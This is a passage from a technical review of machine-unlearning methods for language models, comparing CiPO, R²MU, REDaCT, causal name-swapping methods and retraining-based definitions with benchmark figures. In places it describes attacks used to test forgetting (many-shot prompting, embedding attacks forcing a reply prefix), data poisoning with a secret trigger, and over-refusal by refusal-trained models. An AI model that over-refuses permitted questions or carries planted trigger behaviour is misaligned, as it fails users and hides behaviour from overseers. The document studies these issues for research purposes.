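CiPO keeps the most utility and forgets far more than NPO or Reasoned IDK, the only methods close to it on utility. R²MU does better than CiPO on trace forgetting. With smaller forget sets of 1% and 5%, CiPO beats R²MU on utility, answer forgetting and trace forgetting. CiPO's scores on these three measures are 0.6685, 0.5489 and 0.5450 at 1%, and 0.6311, 0.5152 and 0.6103 at 5%.

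Unlearning may not have caused the zero scores in mathematics. Li and colleagues found that the model released with R-TOFU had already lost its general abilities, scoring zero on GSM8K and 0.2359 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so they trained their own starting model. After unlearning with NPO at 10%, the model scored zero and 0.2357, almost the same as the released model, and the refusal methods gave similar scores. Li and colleagues state that they used their own model throughout, but if these baselines started from the released one, they were already failing at mathematics before unlearning.

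The baselines' scores also depend on when training stops. Yoon and colleagues use the last epoch at which utility is at least 0.6, while Li and colleagues choose the best result on validation data. Under the first rule, gradient ascent on the traces alone scored 0.7058 for utility, 0.5688 for answer forgetting and 0.4608 for trace forgetting with the 1% forget set. These scores are roughly level with CiPO's, although the starting models differed. With the 10% forget set, gradient ascent's two forgetting scores were 0.3294 and 0.3112, well below CiPO's, so CiPO's advantage is clearer with larger forget sets.

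Shared wording lowers the answer-forgetting score even when the forgotten fact is gone, so a score of 0.55 does not mean that 45% of the knowledge remains. In the Taipei example, 15 of the 18 words in the original answer reappear in the replacement, counting each part of a name as a word. Word overlap is 0.83, which enters the score as 0.17. Even if the other two measures were perfect, the harmonic mean for this answer would be 0.375, although the name is gone.

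*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) reports a related fault in the trace score. R²MU answered one question about an author's award with more than 1,500 punctuation marks. Another method produced two harmless sentences followed by a refusal. The two trace-similarity measures gave the punctuation a better forgetting score because the harmless sentences matched the start of the original trace. The same reversal occurred on 96% of the questions in the 10% forget set.

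When Maccoby and Wang reran R²MU with a language model as the judge, 95% to 100% of the non-leaking responses to forget-set questions were incoherent. They used the damaged R-TOFU release, but the figure was still 91% on a second model they trained themselves. Li and colleagues' runs of R²MU probably produced fewer incoherent answers, since such answers would have scored well above 0.51 for answer forgetting.

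### Results on real people

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues looked for facts about public figures that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had learned in its original training, such as Daniel Defoe's year of birth. They kept 260 questions that the model had answered correctly in two separate rounds, and put half of the question–answer pairs in the forget set and half in the retain set. Nobody knows which training documents the model learned these facts from, so the pairs in the forget set stand in for those documents.

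A language model judged whether each answer was correct and rated how much each trace revealed, from 0 to 1. These measures do not penalise a replacement for resembling the original sentence. Li and colleagues repeated the test on a second model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. A dash means the model no longer produced a proper trace.

| Method | Llama: forget accuracy | Llama: trace leakage | Llama: retain accuracy | Qwen: forget accuracy | Qwen: trace leakage | Qwen: retain accuracy |
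|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.8000 | 0.7945 | 0.7907 | 0.8217 | 0.8713 | 0.7778 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.2888 | – | 0.3720 | 0.3953 | – | 0.5851 |
| NPO | 0.3721 | – | 0.2296 | 0.3953 | – | 0.4741 |
| Direct IDK | 0.2635 | 0.2493 | 0.3926 | 0.0388 | 0.0636 | 0.0593 |
| Answer IDK | 0.0542 | 0.6354 | 0.1037 | 0.2636 | 0.8481 | 0.2963 |
| Reasoned IDK | 0.5503 | 0.5260 | 0.4963 | 0.0070 | 0.4193 | 0 |
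| R²MU | 0.3488 | 0.4535 | 0.7037 | 0.2480 | – | 0.2593 |
| CiPO | 0.3178 | 0.4446 | 0.8148 | 0.3411 | 0.4750 | 0.7407 |

CiPO balanced forgetting and retention best on both models. The refusal methods also lost most of the facts they were supposed to keep in nearly every case, which supports Li and colleagues' warning about over-refusal. On the Llama-based model, R²MU forgot almost as much as CiPO but retained 11 percentage points less. After R²MU training, the Qwen-based model lost its reasoning traces and most of the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

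CiPO's retain accuracy may overstate how much the model retains in general, because the half of the questions used to measure it also appears to supply the retain term in the loss. If so, the score shows that the model kept facts it was still training on, and is weaker evidence about facts outside both halves.

Li and colleagues claim in their abstract that CiPO completely removes knowledge from both the trace and the answer, but their results contradict this. After CiPO, the Llama-based model still answered nearly a third of the questions from the forget set correctly, and the average leakage in its traces was more than half its original level. Some correct answers could be lucky guesses, but the judge's leakage ratings suggest that not all of them were. Li and colleagues also caution that unlearning is no guarantee and that adversarial prompts may still extract the information.

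### Which parts of CiPO matter

Li and colleagues removed one component at a time in the test with 1% of the invented authors. The warm-up alone left utility high but produced almost no forgetting. Removing the SimPO term reduced forgetting the most. So training on a replacement response did little to displace the original, and most of the forgetting came from making the original less likely. Removing either the warm-up or the likelihood term reduced both utility and answer forgetting.

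Using a fixed set of rejected responses also substantially weakened forgetting. *CUSE* (2026), which applies counterfactual unlearning to a model that handles images and text, reports a similar effect. With fixed responses, the model still answered 57% of classification questions about the forget set correctly, but it answered only 11% correctly when training used its current responses. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the figures were 48% and 10%.

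### The costs of training on falsehoods

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, cite CiPO as part of a trend toward counterfactual methods. They identify two problems that could affect CiPO, although they did not test it and the two models they used do not write reasoning traces.

The first is damage to other knowledge. Ye and colleagues divide the accuracy lost on retained questions by the accuracy lost on forgotten ones, so a lower ratio is better. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ratio was 0.28 for gradient ascent, 0.33 for NPO, about 0.5 for two refusal methods, and between 0.61 and 1.30 for three counterfactual methods. By the same calculation, CiPO's results on real people give a ratio of about zero for the Llama-based model and 0.08 for the Qwen-based one. These ratios are much better, subject to the doubt about CiPO's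 retain questions.

Ye and colleagues trace much of the damage to contradictory replacements. One training text might put Stephen King's birthplace in Beijing and another in Tokyo, so each undoes part of the other's effect. Nearly half of the pairs of counterfactual texts they examined pushed the model's parameters in conflicting directions, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true texts. When they wrote a consistent false biography for each person and generated all the texts from it, accuracy on the forgotten facts fell from 49% to 38%, with almost no change in retained knowledge. The improvement disappeared if even a tenth of the texts came from the old, inconsistent set.

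CiPO's prompts handle one question at a time, so the replacements may be inconsistent across an author's 20 questions. The model may learn that the author born in Taipei on 15 April 1992 is Shun-Lin Kao, while the name Wei-Jun Chen still appears in other questions about the same man. Li and colleagues could fix this by inventing one full profile per author before generating any traces, although this would take more computation.

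The second problem is that a model trained to state falsehoods about some people may start to invent facts about other subjects. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model avoids inventing content, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 71% before unlearning, between 38% and 45% after the three counterfactual methods, and about 66% after gradient ascent or NPO. Li and colleagues report no comparable test. CiPO's good results on mathematics and general knowledge do not rule this problem out, because a model can keep those abilities and still become more likely to make up an answer.

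### Blocking leaks without changing the model

Maccoby and Wang's own method, REDaCT, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A small classifier checks each sentence of the trace for information from the forget set. When it finds a leak, REDaCT discards that sentence and everything after it, inserts a learned vector into the model's input, and lets the model continue, which normally leads to a refusal. On the 10% forget set, the judge found no leaks in the answers and very few in the traces, and utility was 0.786, compared with 0.787 for the original model. The classifier raised no false alarms on the retain set. Over-refusal therefore comes from training a model on refusals, and refusing only when a leak occurs avoids it. However, REDaCT does not remove the knowledge, and anyone who obtains the model can run it without the classifier.

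*STaR* (Zhou, Cong and colleagues, 2026) also intervenes while the model is writing, by blocking forbidden phrases and close paraphrases of them. *LEMUR* (2026) extends this kind of intervention to models that reason about images.

Zhou and colleagues test whether forgetting persists when the model generates its response differently. Yoon and colleagues had found that it often does not. After four epochs of Direct IDK, a model seemed to have forgotten everything when it reasoned normally, but when they forced it to skip the trace or keep it very short, its answers again overlapped heavily with the ones it was trained to forget. Skipping the trace removes the route through C in the causal graph and leaves the direct arrow F → A, which the training had evidently not removed. Li and colleagues do not report results for CiPO with the trace skipped or shortened.

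## Forgetting as removing a confounder

CiPO trains a model toward one false answer per question. An earlier method averages the model's predictions over many alternative sets of facts. Yujian Liu, Yang Zhang, Tommi Jaakkola and Shiyu Chang derived this average from a different causal graph in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2024. Li and colleagues cite the method as a motivation.

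Liu and colleagues wanted a model to forget one person without forgetting everything else in the documents about that person, which they call targeted unlearning. For example, the Wikipedia page on Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian born in 1819, gives his birthplace as Rantzau and places Rantzau in Holstein. After unlearning, the model should no longer be able to answer where Wattenbach was born, but should still be able to answer where Rantzau is.

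### The original "Who's Harry Potter" method

Eldan and Russinovich (2023) introduced the idea of swapping names in *Who's Harry Potter?*, where they tried to make Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books. They rejected gradient ascent because it also penalises ordinary language. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", penalising "Harry" mostly makes the model unlearn what "my name is" means. They instead looked for the word that a model with no knowledge of the books would have predicted.

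GPT-4 listed about 1,500 distinctive terms from the books with generic substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Jon" for "Harry". Eldan and Russinovich ran the original model on the altered text, then trained it to make the same predictions on the unaltered text. They combined this with a second technique, which trains a copy of the model further on the books and looks for tokens that the copy favours more than before. With v for a model's raw scores for each possible next token, the corrected scores are

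v_generic = v_baseline − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_baseline)

where v_reinforced comes from the further-trained copy, v_baseline comes from the original model reading the altered text, and α is 5. The training label is the token with the highest corrected score.

The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for the model's original training. A score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007 over 300 prompts, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, fell only from 0.577 to 0.557. Swapping terms without the second technique could reach the same familiarity score, but HellaSwag accuracy then fell to 0.54.

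Name swapping also caused a new error. When Harry introduces himself in the book, the altered text makes "Jon" the likely next word, so the model learns that Harry calls himself Jon. Eldan and Russinovich reduced the problem by leaving repeated names out of the training loss and lowering the probability of substitutes for terms that had already appeared.

### Facts about a person as a common cause

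Liu and colleagues use a causal graph to try to explain why swapping names works. Its variables are the text so far (X), its continuation (Y), and the facts about the target (E). If X is "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of", then Y is "Rantzau". The writer put 1819 in X and Rantzau in Y because both are true of Wattenbach. The facts therefore affect both X and Y, which makes E a confounder. The graph also has an arrow from X to Y.

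In reality, E has only one value, (1819, Rantzau). Like the forget set in CiPO's definition, it has to vary for the calculation to be meaningful, so Liu and colleagues imagine parallel worlds in which Wattenbach was a different person, such as one born in New York in 1923. They also note that the graph describes how people write text about the world, not how a language model produces its output.

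Suppose these two lives are equally likely and writers always tell the truth. Among texts that give Wattenbach's birth year as 1819, the birthplace is always Rantzau, so P(Y = Rantzau | X = x) = 1. Now suppose somebody writes "1819" regardless of the facts. The year is then no longer evidence of which life he led, so P(Y = Rantzau | do(X = x)) = 0.5.

Liu and colleagues want the unlearned model to output this second distribution. The backdoor formula gives it, with E as the confounder:

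P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_e P(Y | X = x, E = e) P(E = e)

The paper describes the result as the direct path from X to Y, free of the target's facts. Strictly, setting X removes only the arrow E → X. The arrow E → Y remains, so the continuation in each imagined world still depends on that world's facts. Averaging over E then removes this dependence.

### The two assumptions

The graph assumes that Y does not affect X. This assumption fails for a sentence such as "Germany is the birth country of Wattenbach", where the writer probably chose Germany because the sentence was going to be about Wattenbach. Most Wikipedia sentences about a person begin with the name, so the problem is rare in the documents Liu and colleagues used. For other documents, they suggest first rewriting the text in Wikipedia's style. The rewritten version does not need to be true.

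The other assumption concerns everyone and everything else. Facts about other people and places also affect both parts of a text, so they could open further backdoor paths. Liu and colleagues hold these facts at their real values and treat their effects as part of the arrow from X to Y. An appendix states this as a conditional distribution, with E_i for the target's facts and E_−i for all other facts:

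P(Y | do(X = x), E_−i = e_−i) = Σ_{e_i} P(Y | X = x, E_i = e_i, E_−i = e_−i) P(E_i = e_i | E_−i = e_−i)

This version matches targeted unlearning more closely because only the target's facts vary. It also explains why an existing language model can help estimate the first factor, because the model's training data already reflect the real values of the other facts. For the second factor, Liu and colleagues assume that the target is equally likely to have the life of any real person.

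### Borrowing facts from other people

The developer has only a model trained in the real world, where E has its real value. To estimate what that model would write about Wattenbach if he had led another life, Liu and colleagues have it write about somebody else and then change the name:

1. Replace Wattenbach's name in the text with a substitute, such as Paul Marston.
2. Run the original model on the altered text, preceded by the instruction "Complete the following passage about Paul Marston". The instruction helps because the text may still contain facts about Wattenbach that conflict with the new name.
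3. Wherever the model gives probability to the substitute's name, move that probability to Wattenbach's name.
4. Repeat with 20 substitutes and average the 20 distributions with equal weights.

The average is the teacher distribution. A copy of the model, the student, then learns to match it at every token of Wattenbach's Wikipedia page, with the original text as its input. Writing x_1:k for the first k tokens of the page, P̂ for the teacher distribution and P_θ′ for the student's, the loss is

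ℓ = Σ_k KL( P̂(Y | do(X = x_1:k)) ‖ P_θ′(Y | X = x_1:k) )

Training takes less than ten minutes on two graphics cards and uses no retain set. Liu and colleagues also trained on invented biographies of the targets instead of their real pages, which produced nearly as much forgetting. A developer could therefore make a model unlearn a person without collecting true information about them.

The 2023 method corresponds to using a single substitute and skipping both the instruction and the step that restores the name. The graph also explains the "my name is Jon" error. The intervention should change the facts about a person but not their identity, and a method that never restores the name changes both. When Liu and colleagues skipped that step and substituted Donald Trump for the French actress Dany Robin, the student answered a question about her birth name with Trump's.

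However, only the name swapping in Eldan and Russinovich's method is a special case. The further-trained copy of the model has no counterpart in the graph, and Liu and colleagues left it out when they re-implemented the method for comparison. They also train on the teacher's whole distribution, whereas Eldan and Russinovich trained only on its most likely token.

### A small average

In the four-city example, suppose the developer uses four substitutes for the invented author, and the model has no information about any of them. Each substitute's name suggests a different city. For each substitute, the model gives that city a probability of 0.60 and "I don't know" 0.40.

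| Substitute's name | Lisbon | Oslo | Quito | Turin | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Norwegian | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Spanish | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Italian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

With any one substitute name, the most likely reply is a city. Averaging over the four names lowers each city's probability to 0.60 / 4 = 0.15, because each name produces a different city, while "I don't know" stays at 0.40 and becomes the most likely reply. Liu and colleagues explain in essentially this way their finding that more substitutes lead to fewer invented facts. The last row does not depend on the city in the real document, so a model that matched it would also satisfy Y ⊥ F | Q.

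### Results on real people

To test the method, Liu and colleagues built WPU (Wikipedia Person Unlearning), a benchmark covering 100 real people whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 2,000 views a month. They excluded celebrities because facts about celebrities appear in so many documents that removing those facts would damage the model. GPT-4 wrote questions from each page, and they kept only those that Llama-2-7B-chat could answer without seeing the page. This left 476 questions about these 100 people. The benchmark also has 1,826 questions about subjects their pages link to, such as Rantzau, and 493 about famous people.

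WPU has five criteria. The model should reveal nothing correct about the target, answer other questions as before, write sensible text, admit ignorance instead of inventing facts, and withstand two attacks. The many-shot attack puts up to 100 ordinary questions and answers before the real question. The embedding attack adds numerical vectors to the input and optimises them until the model begins its reply with a phrase such as "Here's the answer to your question!"

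The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-chat on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The forgetting scores come from tests in which the model had to forget two people at a time, and the refusal and quality scores come from a separate comparison. Any reply indicating that the information is unavailable counts as a refusal.

| Method | Refusals | Text quality | Forgetting | Forgetting, many-shot attack | Forgetting, embedding attack |
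|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| NPO | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Instruction to forget | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 2023 name swap | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| New method, one name | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| New method, 20 names | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Telling the model in its prompt to forget the person worked well except under attack, which suggests that the knowledge was still there. Gradient ascent caused the most forgetting but also made the model produce gibberish, most of which the judge counted as refusals. The refusal rate is therefore informative only alongside the quality score. Only the 20-name version did well in every column.

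Liu and colleagues write that, with their method, the model replies to over 90% of questions by indicating that the information is unavailable, but the rate in their table is 84%. The higher figure may come from their charts, which divide each score by that of the best method. Here the best method is the instruction to forget, which scores 88%, and 84% divided by 88% is 95%.

When asked about the professions of Benedetto Varchi, a humanist, historian and poet, the one-name model replied that he was a Swiss-Italian physician, naturalist and philosopher. The 20-name model replied that it couldn't find any information on a person of that name.

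The method still removed some unrelated knowledge, which Liu and colleagues suggest may come from interactions between different facts in the model. Experiments in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) support the idea that such interactions matter. A fact was harder to remove when the model had learned it from a passage that also contained facts to keep, as Wikipedia biographies usually do, and easier when the passage described each fact separately.

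### One name or twenty

In the test with two people to forget, Liu and colleagues varied the number of names and did 30 runs for each number. Using more names led to fewer invented facts, both from the teacher distribution itself and from the student trained on it. The student also refused when asked questions, although it had seen only Wikipedia text during unlearning. Overall scores also rose and varied less between runs.

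The main score on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors that R-TOFU extends, comes from a statistical test of whether the unlearned model's outputs can be distinguished from the retrained model's. The two versions of the new method scored best in two of the three settings. NPO scored higher when the model had to forget 5% of the authors, but it used retain data and lost more general knowledge. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, the one-name version came closer to the retrained model than the 20-name version did.

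The TOFU test compares the probability a model assigns to false variants of an answer with the probability it assigns to a paraphrase of the true one. After training with 20 names, the ratio was often close to 1, meaning that the two probabilities were similar. The retrained model's ratios were more extreme. It was never trained on text about these authors, but it still assigned much higher probability to some answers than to others, and so did the one-name model.

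Averaging over many names gives a result like the four-city model, which assigns each city a probability of 0.25. Using one name gives a result like the model retrained on a single random document, which confidently names one city. If the developer picks the names without looking at the target's facts, neither model's answer reveals the real city, so independence doesn't determine how many names to use. A developer who wants the model to express uncertainty should use many, and one who wants to match the retrained model should use few.

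### Later tests

*The Boy Who Survived* (2024) argued that removing Harry Potter from a model is harder than Eldan and Russinovich had reported. According to *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024), their original Harry Potter model denied that a book series called "Harry Potter" existed, but described *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* as a mystery novel by Chris Moriarty.

*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) also used WPU because people with a limited online presence make a realistic case for unlearning, though it was hard to find people in similar professions to test for unintended forgetting.

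Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed later evaluation in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*. They argue that name swapping adds false associations without removing the true one. When they applied their version of the method to two people at a time on WPU, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 9% of questions about the targets, and Qwen2.5-7B only 12%. The models mostly invented answers to the rest. For example, the Llama model gave New York City as Benedetto Varchi's birthplace. It also described Rantzau as a village in New York State, although targeted unlearning should leave facts about other subjects unchanged.

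Sun and colleagues then asked questions that contained possible answers. The Llama model said "yes" to every yes/no question about a target, whether the suggested answer was true or false. Such responses are useless to a user, but they also don't reveal which answer is true. Multiple-choice questions revealed more. With five options, the model chose the right one 37% of the time, compared with 74% before unlearning and 20% for random guessing. For one pair of people, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% after unlearning.

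These results do not directly contradict the 84% refusal rate, because the methods differ. Sun and colleagues had a teacher model write passages about unrelated people and put the target's name into them, whereas Liu and colleagues average 20 predictions on the target's own page. Sun and colleagues call their method "WHP+", a name first used for the one-name version. But even that version refused 82% of the time in the 2024 tests on Llama 2. How often a model refuses must therefore depend heavily on the starting model, the implementation details, or both. Liu and colleagues reported similar trends for their 20-name version on Llama-3-8B, so a newer model alone may not explain the gap.

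### Whether other people's facts can stand in

The derivation averages over the actual biographies of real people, but the experiments use 20 substitute names made up by GPT-4. Liu and colleagues chose made-up names because they found that lesser-known names made unlearning more effective. A model has no biography of "Theopompus Philotheou" to draw on, so the teacher distribution is an average of guesses. This is arguably a better target than the one in the derivation, since a model that had never been trained on text about Wattenbach would also have to guess about him.

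A model that had never seen the forget set could still make guesses from the author's name. The 20 substitutes have German, Italian, Greek, Scandinavian and English names, among others, so averaging them loses whatever the target's name suggests. The invented author's Portuguese-looking surname should still make "Lisbon" the most likely guess, but the average in the table above gives every city the same probability. Substitutes with Portuguese surnames would preserve this clue. Liu and colleagues do something similar for the books in TOFU, replacing a title such as *Shale Stories* with *Slate Tales* so that the model can still infer the subject from the title.

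A more serious problem arises when facts the model keeps imply facts it should forget. If the page on Rantzau names Wattenbach among the people born there, then holding the facts about Rantzau fixed leaves only one possible birthplace for him. P(E_i | E_−i) is then concentrated on that town, so a uniform average over other people's lives is wrong. WPU is unlikely to reveal this error, because GPT-4 had instructions to write questions about linked subjects that didn't depend on knowledge of the target.

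Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested a closely related assumption, that facts no model ever learned are a fair stand-in for forgotten facts of the same kind. If they are, an unlearned model should predict both about equally well, and the paper used this comparison as a check. They trained small models on unrelated invented facts, along with comparison models that skipped the facts to be forgotten. On a final set of test questions, the check correctly rejected the model that knew the facts in all 45 cases and accepted the comparison model in 44.

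On TOFU, every unlearned model failed the same check. The official retrained model, which had never seen the forgotten authors, predicted the answers about them much better than answers it had no way to infer, because part of their content could be inferred from the retained data. Yang and Yeung prove that, under their assumptions, the right level of forgetting cannot be determined from never-learned facts in such cases. Liu and colleagues instead use substitutes to build a training target, but a stranger can stand in for the person being forgotten only under the same condition, that the facts about that person cannot be inferred from the rest of the training data.

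The developer then has to choose whether to remove those clues too. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) maps the facts that a model knows about the Harry Potter books, including which facts support others, in order to find and remove those from which the model could work out a forgotten fact. Removing these supporting facts goes beyond targeted unlearning, since some of them may be about other characters.

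### Setting the input and cutting arrows

For a model that writes no reasoning trace, Liu and colleagues' formula has the same form as the one for cutting the arrow from the forget set to the answer by substituting a random document, with the text x in place of the question q and the facts e in place of the substitute document f′. Both formulas average over values that the cause might have had.

The do-operator matters less here than the word "deconfounding" suggests. Anyone who types a question into a model already sets X from outside, regardless of the facts about Wattenbach. The original model still answers "Rantzau" because training has stored that fact in its parameters. Only averaging over alternative facts changes the answer. CiPO's definition instead intervenes on the arrows out of the forget set, where the influence enters the model. Liu and colleagues' graph, unlike CiPO's, has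 no separate variable for a trace, although their method could treat a trace as more text to continue.

The two definitions can also require forgetting different things, because a fact is distinct from the documents that state it. If the retain set contains an interview about the author's childhood in Lisbon, cutting the arrows from the forget set leaves the interview's influence in place, so the model may still answer "Lisbon". Liu and colleagues vary the birthplace itself, so their teacher distribution depends on neither the forget-set document nor the interview.

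Removing a document's influence can also weaken the model's knowledge of other facts in it, which targeted unlearning should preserve. For example, if the document mentions that Lisbon has a famous tower, the model could become less sure about the tower.

| | Liu and colleagues | CiPO |
|---|---|---|
| Cause to remove | Facts about the target | The forget set |
| Intervention | Set the text, then average over possible facts | Cut the arrows from the forget set to the trace and answer |
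| Same fact in the retain set | The model should forget it | The model may still state it |
| Other facts in the document | The model should keep them | The model loses what it learned from this document |
| Training target | An average of 20 distributions for each token | One false trace and answer for each question |

The first approach suits a person who wants a model to stop revealing their private details, wherever it learned them. The second suits a publisher who wants the influence of a particular text removed but has no claim over the same facts in other sources. A model retrained without the publisher's text would still learn those facts from the other sources.

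## Forgetting as matching a model retrained without the data

The classical definition of machine unlearning treats every request like the publisher's. It requires the unlearned model to match a model retrained on the retain set R instead of the training data D.

### What the standard settles

Cutting the forget set's arrows doesn't specify what should replace it, but retraining settles this by removing the forget set and putting nothing in its place. In the four-city example, the retrained model answers "Lisbon" with probability 0.55 and each of the other cities with probability 0.15, so the unlearned model should match those probabilities.

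*Position* defends the retraining standard because it determines what a model should forget without relying on anyone's preferences. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his biography, his books, quotations from them or discussion of their adaptations, and somebody has to choose. Similarly, if a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, somebody has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. When a request names particular training records instead, retraining without them settles such questions.

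The standard also covers influence beyond stored facts. Suppose a developer trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model, and later has to unlearn it. A model that refuses to answer the original problems would pass a test on those problems but keep the general skill it gained. Under the retraining standard, it must lose whatever part of that skill the retrained model lacks. Data poisoning is a harsher test, because an attacker designs the poisoned examples to plant a behaviour, such as a response to a secret trigger. *Position* cites experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the planted behaviour.

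Requiring an unlearned model to match a retrained one also rules out forgetting too much. Many benchmarks give better scores to models whose answers share fewer words with the original answer, so a model that always refuses does very well. But a retrained model would still get some answers partly right, so less overlap does not always mean a closer match.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

The initial parameters and the order of the data vary randomly between training runs, so Train(D) is a probability distribution over models. Unlearning is exact if, for every dataset D and every forget set F within it, Unlearn(Train(D), F) has the same distribution as Train(R). Xu and colleagues stress that agreement on a finite list of questions is not enough.

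Large models rarely allow exact unlearning, so most formal work uses an approximate version borrowed from differential privacy, a standard for protecting individuals' data. An unlearning method is (ε, δ)-approximate if, for every set S of possible models,

P(Unlearn(Train(D), F) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(Train(R) ∈ S) + δ

P(Train(R) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(Unlearn(Train(D), F) ∈ S) + δ

The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small further difference. The same limits hold for anything computed from the model, including its answers.

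If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, then e^ε is 1.105. The retrained model answers "Lisbon" with probability 0.55, so the first inequality limits the unlearned model's probability of that answer to at most 1.105 × 0.55 + 0.01 = 0.62. Applying both inequalities to the other three cities, which have a combined probability of 0.45, narrows the allowed range for "Lisbon" to between 0.49 and 0.60. The original model, at 0.91, is outside this range, as are a model that suppresses "Lisbon" to 0.01 and one that always refuses.

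Larger values of ε give a much weaker guarantee. At ε = 3, the factor e^ε is about 20, and the original model would satisfy both inequalities on this question without any unlearning, whichever city its document named. A large δ is also dangerous, because a developer who retrained 99 times out of 100 and otherwise returned the original model would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.01, even at ε = 0.

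If the retain set doesn't depend on what the forgotten document says, exact unlearning makes the output Y independent of the forget set F given the question Q (Y ⊥ F | Q). The converse fails because a model that always refuses also satisfies this condition, yet it doesn't behave like the retrained model.

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah et al., 2025) uses a more general definition that falls between the two. It requires the unlearned model to be close to the output of some algorithm, not necessarily ordinary training, that never sees the forget set. With ε = δ = 0, this requires only that the final model's distribution depend on nothing but R, which is the causal definition's independence applied to parameters with the retain set held fixed. For its own guarantee, the paper mostly compares two runs of the same unlearning procedure, one starting from the original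 model and the other from a model trained on R alone. An observer can then hardly tell whether the forget set was used in training, but the procedure may have changed both models, so neither has to resemble an ordinary retrained one.

The method first limits the size of the model's parameter vector to a fixed radius. It then fine-tunes the model on the retain set, limiting the size of each update and adding random noise to the parameters at every step. No step uses the forget set, and the noise gradually hides the starting parameters. A developer could instead add all the noise at once, but with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 each parameter would need noise with a variance of about 94 times the squared radius. Over 10,000 steps with a suitably low learning rate, each step needs a variance of about 0.04 times the squared radius, and the training between steps can repair some of the damage from the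 noise. Earlier proofs required convex or smooth loss functions, which excludes many neural networks.

### Retraining as an intervention

The retraining standard is already causal. In a graph where the training data affect the parameters and the parameters affect the output, retraining sets the first variable from outside:

P(Y = y | Q = q, do(D := R))

Retraining removes the document and leaves everything else unchanged, which is the intervention do(F = none). This differs from looking at models that happened never to train on the document. The document might be missing from their data because its author was too obscure for anyone to write about, in which case other texts about the author would be missing too.

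*Explain, Then Forget*, the October 2026 paper on recommendation systems, writes retraining as P(Y | do(H := H_r)), where H is the record of users' past behaviour and H_r is that record without the deleted entries. Shops that rent a recommendation model from a cloud provider cannot retrain it, so the paper approximates retraining with a local change. For each recommended item, the provider looks for the smallest set of the user's past interactions whose removal would push the item off the list. Each interaction gets a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much it supports the recommendation. When the user withdraws an interaction, the shop lowers the item's score from s to s − αsw, where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1 and w = 0.4, a score of 0.8 falls to 0.48.

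In causal terms, the method replaces the arrow from the model to the recommendation with an arrow from this explanation, and intervenes on the explanation. The paper calls the design "causally motivated rather than fully identified", so the local change is not guaranteed to give the same result as do(H := H_r). For example, a user's click also affects what the model recommends to other people, and adjusting that user's list does not remove that effect.

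The paper uses two types of model, BPR and LightGCN, to compare recommendation quality after deleting 1% of interactions. The figures below are hit rates, roughly how often the top ten recommendations include something the user chose.

| Data and model | Original | Retrained | Local change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, BPR | 0.7520 | 0.7419 | 0.7373 |
| MovieLens-1M, LightGCN | 0.7680 | 0.7649 | 0.7584 |
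| Netflix, BPR | 0.8550 | 0.7805 | 0.8527 |
| Netflix, LightGCN | 0.8647 | 0.8122 | 0.8627 |

On Netflix, the local change stays within 0.003 of the original model and far from the retrained one. The paper counts this as a success because users still get good recommendations, but the result does not meet the retraining standard. However, the BPR model's fall from 0.8550 to 0.7805 is surprisingly large for a 1% deletion, so part of the gap may come from how the retraining was done.

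The paper also measured how often an attacker could tell whether an interaction had been in the training data. For BPR on the smallest dataset, MovieLens-100K, the attacker was right 98% of the time with the original model, 54% with the retrained model and 85% after the local change. For LightGCN with 10% of interactions deleted from the Netflix data, the figures were almost 100%, 71% and 50%, so the local change lowered the attacker's accuracy too far to match the retrained model. The local change is clearly faster, taking 2.8 seconds per request for BPR on Netflix against 528 for retraining, although the provider also needs about eight seconds per user to prepare the explanations.

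### CaMU: retraining as a change of graph

In *CaMU*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier represented retraining as a change from one causal graph to another. They describe their work as the first causal interpretation of unlearning in deep models. They study image classifiers, and the graph has four variables: the forget set F, the retain set R, the model's internal representation Z and its output Y.

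Before unlearning, F and R each have arrows to Z and Y, and Z has an arrow to Y. Arrows also run both ways between F and R to represent the information they share. Unlearning has to remove F → Z, F → Y and both arrows between F and R, leaving only R → Z, R → Y and Z → Y. The arrows F → Z and F → Y closely resemble the ones that Li and colleagues cut, with the representation in place of the reasoning trace.

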